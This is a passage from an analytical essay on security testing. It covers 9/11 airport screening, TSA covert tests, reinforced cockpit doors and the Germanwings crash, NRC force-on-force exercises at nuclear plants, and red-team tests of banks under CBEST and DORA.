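Criminals could also avoid the chip by shopping online, where a buyer only has to type in the card's details. Hogan testified that they used stolen data both to make counterfeit cards and to buy goods online. The British figures presented at the hearing did not separate online purchases, so they cannot show how much fraud moved there. They do show that the chip appears more successful when only domestic losses are counted. Those losses showed a large improvement in 2007, even though criminals made more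 money from counterfeit British cards than the year before.

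## Airport checkpoints and locked cockpit doors

Nineteen hijackers passed through airport checkpoints and boarded four American airliners on 11 September 2001. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, had required airlines and airports to follow its rules for stopping hijackers and bombers. Some of these controls failed that morning, and others worked as intended but made no difference because the FAA had planned for attackers who wanted to survive.

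### The rules in force on 11 September 2001

The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that FAA rules did not expressly ban knives with blades under four inches long. The checkpoint guide that airlines wrote with the FAA's help explicitly allowed them, and screeners who found one usually gave it back. The FAA did not consider such knives menacing, and most local laws let people carry them. Finding them would also have required much more sensitive metal detectors, since the existing ones were set to react to about as much metal as a .22-calibre handgun contains. A 1993 proposal to ban all knives had failed because it would have caused more false alarms and longer queues.

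The hijackers reportedly had instructions to use items that checkpoints could not detect. People who called from the planes described knives and, on one flight, box cutters. Some also described Mace and a bomb threat, so small knives may not have been the only weapons.

Airlines also ran a program called CAPPS (Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System) to identify potentially dangerous passengers. Going by the names in the Commission's report, it selected eight of the 19 hijackers. A check-in agent at Washington Dulles airport selected two more, partly because one had no photo identification. But selection affected only checked luggage, which staff either screened for explosives or kept off the plane until its owner had boarded. This was a sensible precaution against a bomber who wanted to live, since he would have to fly with his own bomb, but it did nothing to stop a hijacker who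 planned to die on the flight and had his weapon in his pocket. Until 1997 selected passengers also had their hand luggage searched, but the FAA dropped this requirement when it computerised the system, mainly because of concerns about discrimination and delays.

On board, crews followed an FAA-approved doctrine called the Common Strategy. According to the Commission's *Staff Statement 4*, it advised them not to try to overpower hijackers, to land as soon as possible and to play for time. The FAA based this on decades of experience with hijackers who wanted asylum or the release of prisoners, and had found that longer hijackings were more likely to end peacefully. This conclusion was reasonable, but it applied only to hijackers with similar aims. A hijacker who wanted to fly the plane into a building could take advantage of a cooperative crew.

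A stronger cockpit door would have made little difference while crews followed this strategy. FAA rules already required crews to keep the door closed and locked in flight, but crews did not always do so. In early 2001 the head of the pilots' union's security committee said that he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

Several controls did not work as specified. Two of the hijackers at Dulles set off both metal detectors, and a screener checked them with a hand-held detector but let them through without finding out what had triggered the alarms. An expert who watched the video for the 9/11 Commission called the screener's work "marginal at best". Even a thorough search, though, might only have turned up a knife that the screener would have handed back. The watchlists offered a better chance of stopping the hijackers. The FAA's no-fly list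 contained just 12 terrorist suspects, while a State Department list had about 60,000, and two of the men who boarded at Dulles had been on it since late August.

The FAA described its defences as layered, so that the failure of one would not be fatal. But prescreening, checkpoints and crew training all depended on the assumption that attackers would not choose to die, so they were all weak against suicide attackers.

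The FAA made this assumption because there had been no hijacking within the United States for a decade, and officials considered bombs deadlier and harder to stop. 9/11 Commission staff told a hearing in January 2004 that the agency's security agenda had centred on a congressional mandate to install explosive-detection equipment and a slow effort to improve checkpoint screening. The mandate addressed a real threat, but complying with it did not require considering what else an attacker might do. SecurityInfoWatch's *17 Years of Inquiries* quotes the Commission's judgment that the FAA's capacity for "aggressive, anticipatory security measures" was especially weak.

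Passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 adapted to the hijackers' tactics before regulators did. The flight took off more than 25 minutes late, and people on board learned by telephone that hijackers had crashed other planes into buildings. They attacked the hijackers, who crashed the plane in a Pennsylvania field before it reached its target.

### Undercover tests at checkpoints

After the attacks, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs or oversees screening at about 440 airports and is now part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Both the TSA and the department's inspector general, an independent watchdog, test checkpoints with red teams, which are groups engaged to attack a system as a real adversary would. Team members pose as passengers and carry hidden guns or imitation bombs.

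ABC News reported in June 2015 that the inspector general's testers had got weapons or imitation bombs past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015) is an unclassified summary that gives no failure rate, but officials took the leaked figure seriously. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the TSA's acting head lost his job because of the disclosure. Inspector General John Roth attributed the failures at eight airports to technology, procedures and human error, and said his testers had "found layers of security simply missing". According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Roth told Congress that the results had not surprised the TSA, because its internal tests had shown much the same.

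If those 70 attempts were a random sample, the true failure rate for attempts of that kind was probably between 88% and 99%, so chance cannot explain the result. A different type of weapon or hiding place might have produced a different rate.

The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) testified that its next checkpoint tests covered 20 airports. Its unclassified summary (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2017) lists vulnerabilities in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and makes eight recommendations. Bach (2017) reported a failure rate of 80%, down from 95% two years earlier. By those figures, screeners went from catching one weapon in 20 to one in five. The public cannot tell whether screeners improved, because the details needed to compare the tests' difficulty are secret.

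Later tests also found weaknesses. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) follows a 2014 report on the same subject. Its public summary again lists problems with people, procedures and equipment but gives no rates.

Some airport workers can enter secure areas with a badge, so an attacker who has one may not need to pass the checkpoint. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* that the TSA failed to enforce its own vetting rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices, and a better body scanner would not stop them from using those badges.

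### Testers, attackers and tests that were too easy

Roth said the 2015 tests were designed to examine the whole checkpoint under real-world conditions. In a statement quoted in TechYes' *TSA screening ineffective homeland security report 2015* (2015), he said it would be misleading to "minimize the rigor" of the tests. But John Pistole, who ran the TSA until the end of 2014, had told Congress that members of the agency's own red team knew the screening procedures and could hide things better than the best terrorists.

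Testers have some advantages over attackers. They do not have to obtain real explosives or build a working bomb, and they do not risk prison if screeners catch them. But a real attacker may have months to prepare, and can choose the airport and the method or recruit an insider. A test can therefore make an attack look easier or harder than it would be.

The clearest evidence of unrealistic tests comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *Aviation Security* (2019) compared tests by TSA headquarters staff with tests by TSA staff at each airport. Both groups used the same scenarios, so screeners should have detected their weapons at similar rates. But in all three six-month periods examined, checkpoint screeners detected more of the local testers' weapons, by a margin larger than the TSA considered acceptable.

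When the auditors watched tests at five airports, they saw several likely reasons why screeners did better on local tests than on headquarters tests. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every local test the auditors watched and failed numerous headquarters tests. The TSA had been reporting the better local results to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

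The TSA carried out 12,000 covert tests in the 2017 fiscal year alone, but running many tests does not make the results accurate if screeners recognise the test bag. The agency later concluded that neither its headquarters results nor its airport results were reliable enough for national analysis. It stopped using the headquarters tests as a quality check in December 2018 and introduced a new programme, Index Testing, in March 2020.

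TSA's Inspection office ran more rigorous tests, including 280 attempts to get assembled bombs past checkpoints at larger airports. It selected airports at random, gave testers detailed cover stories, and told each airport's security director only immediately beforehand. The testers tried several checkpoints at once, then left before word could spread.

### Whether the TSA fixed what testers found

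In 2015 the TSA set up a process to make its offices cooperate in fixing weaknesses. The Inspection office submitted nine vulnerabilities, three of which directly concerned checkpoints or checked baggage. By September 2018 the process itself had resolved none of them. The TSA had closed one after two years because the responsible office had changed its policy. The other eight had been open for between four months and two and a half years, and three of these had waited four to seven months for the TSA to decide who should fix them.

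GAO attributed part of the delay to the TSA having no deadlines and no procedure for handling missed ones. TSA officials also blamed staff changes and the difficulty of replacing technology. The agency had introduced interim measures for some vulnerabilities whose cases were still open. The TSA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since recorded improvements in how the TSA chooses and documents tests.

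A dispute over screening passengers' shoes has raised the same problem. In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to blow up an airliner with explosives hidden in his shoes, and the TSA later made passengers take theirs off for screening. The Department of Homeland Security ended that rule on 8 July 2025. It said that new technology and a "multi-layered security approach" would maintain standards, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*. But the inspector general's red team reportedly found that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively.

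Inspector General Joseph Cuffari considered the matter urgent enough to warn Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security secretary, in a special letter on 26 August. The following month the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that TSA's leaders were not among them, although their agency would have to fix the problem. Cuffari issued his final report on 1 November. *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from Tammy Duckworth's office, gives 30 January 2026 as the legal deadline for the TSA's response. By early March Cuffari had received neither a response nor any evidence for Noem's sworn statement that the department had already carried out all his recommendations.

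The department disputes the criticism, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'* (Price, 2026) reports that Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing in November that the change had never put travellers at risk. Because the test results are secret, outsiders cannot judge who is right about the size of the risk. Passengers in the TSA's PreCheck programme for low-risk travellers had already been keeping their shoes on for years, so the weakness was not entirely new. The new policy extended it to people the TSA had not vetted.

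Secrecy makes sense while a weakness is unfixed, since publishing it would help attackers. But the shoe policy was public, so any attacker could guess that shoes were worth trying. Keeping the details from TSA's leaders made the weakness harder to fix, and a competent attacker could probably have worked out most of them anyway.

### The case for checkpoints

DHS treats risk as a combination of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat depends on an adversary's intent and capability, and vulnerability is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. A 95% failure rate in checkpoint tests does not mean that 95% of attacks would succeed, because an attacker must also avoid discovery while planning, obtain a weapon and make it work. Reid got his explosives onto the plane but failed to light them before passengers and crew overpowered him.

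Checkpoints also restrict the attacker's choice of weapon. The 2001 hijackers were told to avoid detectable items, which suggests that screening influenced them even though it failed to stop them. A bomb small enough to hide in a shoe is harder to build and detonate than one that fills a suitcase. Red-team tests do not measure these effects, because the testers start with a prepared weapon.

Even a poor checkpoint is a serious obstacle to a large group. Suppose it detects 5% of hidden weapons, as the 2015 result implies. If 19 people each carry one and their chances are independent, the chance that all of them get through is

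$$0.95^{19} \approx 0.38.$$

Screeners would therefore catch at least one of them 62% of the time. At the 20% detection rate reported in 2017, they would do so almost 99% of the time. An attacker who can try again after each refusal has a better chance of getting through, but a group is at greater risk with each member screened if one arrest exposes the whole plot. However, people who hide the same weapon in the same way may all get through, and a lone bomber has to pass only once.

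Checkpoints also catch guns that passengers bring by mistake. TSA officers found 6,678 guns in hand luggage in 2024, most of them loaded, and the owners typically said they had forgotten about them. A forgotten gun is much easier to find than one a tester has carefully hidden, so checkpoints can catch many guns and still do poorly in covert tests.

Deterrence is harder to measure. A checkpoint that would probably miss a weapon may still deter an attacker, though reports of a 95% failure rate presumably weaken that effect. A long period without attacks doesn't show whether checkpoints deter them. Fiebig (2019) makes a similar point about computer systems in *Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, observing that the absence of incidents may reflect luck rather than good security. The best argument for checkpoints is that they make attacks more difficult and complicated. That argument is persuasive,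 but it gives little reassurance about a capable attacker who needs to get only one weapon through.

### Reinforced doors and the Germanwings crash

The cockpit door seemed more reliable. In January 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to install doors that could resist bullets and forced entry, and most had to comply by April 2003. The door has to withstand a blow of 300 joules, about the energy of an 80-kilogram person jogging into it. Crews stopped relying on cooperation with hijackers and now learn to keep the door shut whatever happens in the cabin.

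A cockpit door that nobody can open from outside would be dangerous if both pilots became unconscious, so cabin crew on the Airbus A320 can type an emergency code on a keypad. A buzzer sounds in the cockpit, and if nobody responds, the door unlocks briefly. But a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so the pilots also have a switch that blocks the keypad for several minutes. The designers gave the final decision to whoever was in the cockpit because they assumed this person would want to save the aircraft.

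On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. Within a minute the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, found from the flight recorders that over the next ten minutes the door buzzer and the cabin telephone sounded, followed by knocking and finally violent blows on the door. Lubitz did not open it. The plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

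The BEA's final report (2016) concluded that Lubitz had deliberately crashed the aircraft. Nobody could get into the cockpit in time because the door could resist an intruder. He had prepared much as an outside attacker might. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, he briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. German prosecutors found that he had looked up cockpit-door security online in the preceding days.

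A similar crash had occurred in November 2013, when the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane, killing 33 people. Without a reinforced door, someone might have reached the controls on either flight, but that might not have saved it. In 1999, before such doors were standard, the captain of EgyptAir Flight 990 returned to the cockpit during a dive but could not prevent the crash. US investigators attributed the dive to a relief co-pilot.

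The door has also protected passengers from a pilot. In March 2012, the captain of a JetBlue flight began behaving erratically, and the co-pilot locked him out of the cockpit and landed safely. Whether the lock protects or endangers a flight depends on which side of the door the dangerous person is on.

| Situation | What would help | Effect of the locked door |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger tries to break into the cockpit | Keeping the door shut | Helps |
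| A hijacker obtains the emergency code | Blocking the keypad | Helps |
| Both pilots lose consciousness | Getting in quickly | Delays rescue until the code opens the door |
| A pilot alone in the cockpit tries to crash | Getting in at once | Keeps rescuers out |
| A dangerous pilot is outside the cockpit | Keeping the door shut | Helps |

Reinforced cockpit doors are probably worth having on balance. The Germanwings and LAM crashes killed 183 people, about a sixteenth of the number who died in the attacks of September 2001. If the doors prevent even one attack on that scale, they will have saved many more lives than were lost in those two crashes. But nobody can count the hijackings they have prevented, and they add less protection now that passengers are much more likely to fight back. The risk from a pilot behind the door also still needs to be addressed.

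### The two-person rule and second barriers

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times, as American airlines already did. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually take his or her place. The attendant might not be able to overpower the remaining pilot, but could open the door for the other one.

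The recommendation also created risks. Crew members had to swap places whenever a pilot needed the toilet, which could keep the door open longer and make it easier for a hijacker to rush the cockpit. It also put more people within reach of the controls, any of whom might be dangerous. An incident in October 2023 showed that this was possible, although it did not involve the two-person rule. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat of a Horizon Air flight tried to shut down the engines, and the crew had to subdue him.

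In 2016 the European agency relaxed its advice and let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017. The BEA had not recommended changing the lock. It focused on pilots' mental health, because doctors had judged Lubitz unfit to work but had not told his employer. It called for clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and for support to make pilots less afraid to report an illness. These measures could prevent a crisis before a pilot reaches the cockpit, without making it easier for a hijacker to get in.

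US policy has focused more on the moments when the cockpit door is open. For years, flight attendants often blocked the aisle with a drinks trolley while a pilot came out. A 2018 law directed the FAA to require a second barrier in new airliners. Campaigners named the measure after Victor Saracini, captain of one of the planes hijacked in 2001. The FAA's 2023 rule requires the barrier to hold an attacker back for at least five seconds, long enough for the crew to close and lock the main door.

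The rule applied to aircraft built from August 2025, and airlines later obtained an extension to the end of July 2026. Older aircraft may fly for decades without the barrier unless regulators also require airlines to retrofit them. The barrier would make a two-person rule safer by protecting the cockpit while crew members change places, but on its own it does nothing to stop a pilot who has already locked the door.

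### What computer security can learn from aviation safety

The same industry has been exceptionally successful at preventing accidents. In *Airline Safety* (2024), Barnett and Reig Torra of MIT estimate that the worldwide risk of death on a commercial flight fell by a factor of about 39, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Fiebig, a computer-security researcher, argues that his field should copy the methods behind this success.

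Fiebig attributes much of the improvement to public investigations followed by binding rules. In 1960 two airliners collided over New York in circumstances similar to a collision four years earlier. The FAA investigated in public, identified actions that would have prevented the accident and made them compulsory. By 1989 standards had risen so far that two planes passing two miles apart could prompt the kind of analysis that had once followed a collision.

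He wants governments to investigate major computer breaches in the same way and turn the findings into a shared set of practical rules. Fines would start low and double each time an organisation broke the same rules again. He also wants designers to keep systems safe during any failure, whether or not an attacker caused it.

The proposal would help most with attacks that exploit known mistakes, and preventing repeat breaches would be a real achievement. Fiebig cites the credit-rating company Equifax, which lost the personal data of more than 140 million people after an employee forgot to install an available security update. Equifax was certified to an information-security standard at the time. He also cites the shipping company Maersk, where malicious software spread worldwide because the network had not been divided properly. Heartland might likewise have benefited from a prompt public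 account of the attack on Hannaford.

Accident causes do not adapt to safety fixes. Once crews have learned to remove ice from a wing, the ice does not start bringing down planes in some new way. If ten unrelated faults each cause one accident a year, correcting five of them should halve the number of accidents. An attacker, however, needs only one way into a system. If there are ten, closing five may stop people who know only those five, but a better-informed attacker can use one of the others. The number of successful attacks may hardly change until the remaining routes become too difficult or expensive.

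Since 2001, attackers on aviation have changed methods as each new screening rule made one method harder, and defenders have had to anticipate the next. Richard Reid's shoe bomb in 2001 was followed by a plot to use liquid explosives in 2006, a bomb in a passenger's underwear in 2009 and bombs hidden in printer cartridges sent as air freight in 2010. GAO notes that the TSA introduced new screening in March 2017 after intelligence agencies confirmed that terrorist groups could hide explosives in laptops and other electronics. The rules may still have been worthwhile, since several of these attackers had to use awkward devices that failed.

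Publishing a detailed account of an engine failure helps every airline and does not make other engines more likely to fail, but publishing a detailed account of a checkpoint's blind spot helps attackers until someone fixes it. A sensible compromise is to give the details to everyone who can fix the weakness, set a deadline, and publish the details once the fix is in place. The DHS restrictions on the shoe finding kept the details even from TSA's leaders.

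Fiebig also credits aviation's incentives. Passengers are the airlines' customers and do not want to die in a crash, and regulators can ban an unsafe airline from landing. The same incentives should apply to hijackings, but a longtime FAA security official told the 9/11 Commission that airlines had recognised their self-interest in safety but not "in the security arena", where their approach was to "decry, deny and delay".

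One likely reason is that accident prevention produces much more evidence than security does. Airlines fly millions of times a year, and near misses and worn parts reveal problems before anyone dies. Attacks are so rare that a weak control can go unchallenged for years, and managers may see only its costs. Red teams can supply some of the missing evidence, so regulators of nuclear plants and some banks have made simulated attacks compulsory.

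## Nuclear plants and banks: rules that require simulated attacks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, writes separate rules for accidents and attacks. Parts 50, 52 and 53 of its regulations cover reactor design and operation, including how much radiation people nearby could receive after an accident. Part 73 covers sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. A 2005 law also requires the NRC to test plants' defences with mock attacks at least once every three years. Regulators in Britain and the European Union have similar programmes for banks, in which professional hackers try to break into the banks' working computer systems.

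### Spare pumps and target sets

A spare cooling pump protects a reactor when the first one breaks down, but a saboteur who knows the plant can destroy both. Plants therefore have to identify their target sets. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, defines a target set as the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose spent fuel. To prevent that, guards have to protect at least one element of every set.

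Measures against attackers can make accidents worse, as the locked cockpit door did. An extra locked gate may slow down a saboteur, but also an operator who needs to reach a valve in an emergency. A section of Part 73 requires plants to manage such conflicts. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to replace that section with a shorter, more general requirement. The proposal also acknowledges that the designers of existing reactors did not initially take security into account. Guards and fences at those plants have to protect layouts that engineers chose for other reasons.

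### The design basis threat

Part 73 has included a design basis threat since 1979. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes attackers with military skills who are "willing to kill or be killed" and know which equipment to destroy. They may carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives and attack in several groups from different directions. An insider may disable alarms for them or join the fighting. Operators must also defend against cyber attacks and bombs in vehicles or boats. Unlike the FAA before September 2001, the NRC does not assume that attackers want to survive.

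The published text omits the number of attackers and the size of the bombs. A terrorist group could use those figures to work out how many people it would need, so there is good reason to keep them secret. But without them, people who live near a plant cannot judge how demanding the standard is.

The threat that plants must defend against also has an upper limit, beyond which the government is responsible. Another rule, 10 CFR 50.13, excuses operators from defending against enemies of the United States, including foreign governments, and the NRC says the design basis threat focuses on non-state attackers. Aircraft are the most contentious case. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the NRC, complains that the agency has never required defences against attacks by jets or drones. The NRC has left stopping hijacked planes to the armed forces and aviation authorities.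 Its 2009 security rule does require plants to have procedures for responding to aircraft threats and plans for limiting fires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

It makes sense not to ask power companies to shoot down airliners. But attackers can choose a method that the operator has no duty to stop, and the operator's success in exercises is then weak evidence that the plant would withstand the attack. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, recalls the 9/11 Commission's finding that al-Qaeda considered hitting a nuclear plant near New York. The plotters rejected the idea partly because they wrongly believed the airspace around it was protected.

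### How a mock attack works

The NRC calls its mock attacks force-on-force exercises. In 2025 each inspection included two of them. NRC staff describe the procedure in a background paper.

The inspection starts with a week of planning, in which inspectors tour the site, study its written defence strategy and work through possible attacks in tabletop drills. They write scenarios to test apparent weaknesses, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force then turns each scenario into a detailed attack plan.

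The inspectors return after two weeks, or after three weeks from 2027. The attackers use the time to rehearse. The operator receives the approved attack plans so that its staff can prepare the simulations and the instructions for exercise controllers. It can also object that a scenario is unrealistic or exceeds the design basis threat. The test is therefore fair only if the staff who see the plans don't share them with the guards taking part.

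During the exercise one guard force continues to protect the plant while a second fights the mock attackers, using blank ammunition and laser equipment that records hits. The attackers win if they reach and simulate destroying every element of the chosen target set. The NRC then rates the exercise:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Effective | The defenders protected the target set |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the set, but not all of it |
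| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed the whole set |
| Indeterminate | Something went wrong with the exercise, so the result is unclear |

If inspectors find a serious weakness, the operator must put temporary protection in place where appropriate while it works on a lasting repair.

### The results for 2025

The NRC inspected 17 power plants and one fuel facility this way in 2025. It completed 33 exercises and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. It canceled three more because of bad weather and a lapse in government funding. The two ineffective ratings are 6% of the total, but with so few exercises the underlying failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 20%.

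There were eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025, an average of one a year. Lyman estimates that 5% to 10% of plants fail each year. If inspectors typically visited about 18 sites a year, as they did in 2025, the failure rate based on the published counts would be near the bottom of his range. Both rates are far lower than in the 1990s, when mock attackers succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman agrees that plants have improved significantly since then.

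NRC staff wrote that the exercises still reveal weaknesses "not readily observable through security plans", including at plants that have been through several earlier inspections. Similar exercises might have helped the card companies whose assessors found them compliant.

However, the NRC's grading makes failures look minor. It rated all eight ineffective exercises Green, its lowest category, which means "very low safety or security significance". In each, mock attackers had simulated destroying a set of equipment whose loss would probably damage the core or expose spent fuel. A simulated defeat does not prove that a real attack would have succeeded, and the operator had to correct the problem. Still, a reader who saw only the colour would not know that the mock attackers had succeeded. The NRC withholds the details of security findings to avoid helping real attackers.

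Security findings at all sites fell by 48% in 2025, to 64, while inspections fell by only 10%. The drop may partly reflect better security, but the NRC attributes some of it to a change in how it inspects, and inspectors who check less usually find less. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants. The NRC expects cybersecurity findings to fall as plants gain experience, and it has decided to inspect cybersecurity every three years instead of every two.

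### Advance notice, hired attackers and affordable threats

Guards know when an exercise will take place, whereas a real attacker would try to surprise them. The exercises therefore test how well guards fight when they expect an attack, and reveal much less about how alert they are on an ordinary night. The planning week and the need for a second guard force make complete surprise impractical, and an unannounced mock attack on armed guards could get someone killed. NRC may be right that the exercises are the most realistic evaluation possible "short of an actual attack".

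The industry also supplies the mock attackers. In 2004 its lobbying group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, hired Wackenhut, a security company that also guarded many of the plants, to provide the adversary force. The institute still manages one of the two current teams, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. NRC staff say that inspectors and Special Operations advisers supervise both teams, and that the NRC provides the laser equipment and has written the scenarios itself. These safeguards are substantial, and the two ineffective exercises in 2025 show that the teams sometimes win, but the teams' managers still have an interest in seeing them lose.

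A third complaint is that the threat reflects what operators can afford to defeat as well as what terrorists can do. In 2006 GAO concluded that the NRC's consultations with industry had created the appearance of industry influence on the threat assessment. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff planned to adopt an industry-developed scoring system that would limit how many of the threat's features a scenario could combine, to keep scenarios "reasonable for a private security force to defend against".

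Staff argued that the limit would focus exercises on the most probable attacks, but conceded that people might think the exercises did not test the full threat. They will be right if the limit excludes combinations that the design basis threat allows. Staff also planned to stop testing some tactics in live exercises, such as entering through narrow unattended openings, because they are hard to simulate fairly. A real attacker would have no reason to avoid those routes, which inspectors would assess in other ways.

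### The end of NRC-run exercises

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its security rules. Two months later the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the agency to stop running force-on-force exercises and let operators run their own.

NRC staff recommended more limited changes. They proposed letting operators write the scenarios, subject to NRC approval, and dropping the words "effective" and "ineffective". Losing an exercise would no longer count as a violation in itself. They wanted to keep two exercises per inspection, because a single one may end quickly or test only one line of attack. Their plan would have cut security inspection hours by 41% to 48%.

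The commissioners accepted most of this in April 2026 but allowed only one NRC-run exercise per inspection, alongside a separate inspection of an operator-run exercise. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) also goes further than the staff had proposed. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will only observe a single exercise run by the operator. The agency had been running such inspections since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

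The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defends the changes as a way to focus on the most important security issues with about half the resources, and notes that the agency will review and approve scenarios. Staff also argued for dropping the ratings because they thought ratings encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, when the purpose was to find and fix weaknesses. This concern is reasonable, because an operator that fears a bad mark has a reason to argue for an easier test.

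But the ratings are also the only published measure of how often the attackers win, and staff acknowledged that the yearly report to Congress would have to change without them. The law requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest in the exercises. According to the NRC background paper, the agency does this by using an independent attacking force, standard laser equipment and scenarios it writes itself, none of which it uses when it observes an operator's own exercise. Lyman calls the new plan "legally dubious". But the law lets the NRC decide which safeguards are necessary, so a court might accept different ones. The agency has not yet explained what they would be. Its staff have until June 2028 to produce a transition plan.

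In June 2026 the NRC also proposed changing the security rules themselves. The proposal would remove the minimum of ten armed responders per site and let plants rely partly on the police, or entirely with the commissioners' approval. Plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four. Each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year, although each plant would still hold at least one a year. The whole package, which also covers drug testing and other matters, would save an estimated $45 million to $52 million a year.

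The most important change would redefine successful sabotage. Plants must currently prevent significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, they could instead show that an attack would not release radiation above limits taken from the reactor licensing rules. Lyman objects that terrorists could then cause a meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island without the NRC counting it as radiological sabotage.

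The proposal's rationale is sound for new reactors. Some have no conventional core, and a large guard force adds little if attackers cannot cause a dangerous release whatever they destroy. For an existing plant, the case for it depends on whether the calculation relies on equipment or emergency actions that attackers could also disrupt. The proposal requires operators to consider this, but only for attackers within the design basis threat. The rule was apparently not final by late October 2026, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, called a different measure the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order.

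### Covert tests on live banking systems

The Bank of England launched its testing programme, CBEST, in 2014. Andrew Gracie, a Bank official, said at the launch that it was meant to combine the best available intelligence on attackers with live tests tailored to each firm. The Bank runs CBEST with Britain's other financial regulators, and the programme covers insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure as well as banks.

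The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* divides a test into four phases. During initiation, the firm and its regulators settle the scope, and the firm hires accredited testers. Intelligence specialists then work out who might attack the firm and how. In the penetration-testing phase, a red team imitates those attackers on the systems the firm uses for its daily business. At closure, the firm plans its repairs and takes part in a debrief, and regulators continue to supervise it.

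Most of the firm's staff do not know about the test, so its security team should respond as it would to real intruders. A small control group usually manages the test on a "strict need-to-know basis" and decides in advance how to handle problems, according to the framework for financial firms from CREST, which accredits testers. This secrecy is easier to arrange at a bank than at a nuclear plant, where surprised guards might open fire.

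European central banks introduced a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for firms that the authorities select, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed requirements. Jones Day's *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025) describes them as uniform and binding at every phase.

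According to *DORA Article 26*, a guide to the law, selected firms must be tested at least every three years, with at least 12 weeks of active attacks on live systems. The attackers report within four weeks of finishing. Within ten weeks, they and the defenders go through the test together, so that the defenders learn which steps they missed. Firms may sometimes use their own staff as attackers, but they must use outsiders for at least every third test, and the largest banks must always do so.

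### What the bank testers found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 tests in which red teams used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per firm. The testers imitated state-backed hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders, but many of the weaknesses they exploited were elementary. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check callers' identities. Badly tuned monitoring missed the early stages of attacks, and poorly segmented networks let intruders move from one system to another.

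The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) had reported similar problems, including weak passwords, excessive access rights and poor detection. Some firms noticed the red team but could not contain it, and poor communication arrangements could let an intruder watch staff coordinate their response. The Bank's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) had "again" stressed basic security measures. This repetition suggests that firms are not learning enough from one another's tests, even though the Bank publishes the findings for that purpose. It does not show that firms ignored their own results, because the reviews may cover different firms each year.

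In 2025, firms assessed their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and their scores exceeded their targets in all four areas. This does not contradict the red teams' results, because a firm can have good intelligence and still have weak passwords. But the red teams' results are much more informative about what an intruder could do.

The figure of 469 is hard to interpret because the Bank does not say how many tactics failed, or how many red teams reached a system whose loss would have disrupted an important service. A red team could succeed at dozens of small steps and still be stopped before reaching such a system.

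### Cost, secrecy and the power to fail a firm

| | US nuclear plants (2025 procedure) | CBEST | EU tests under DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
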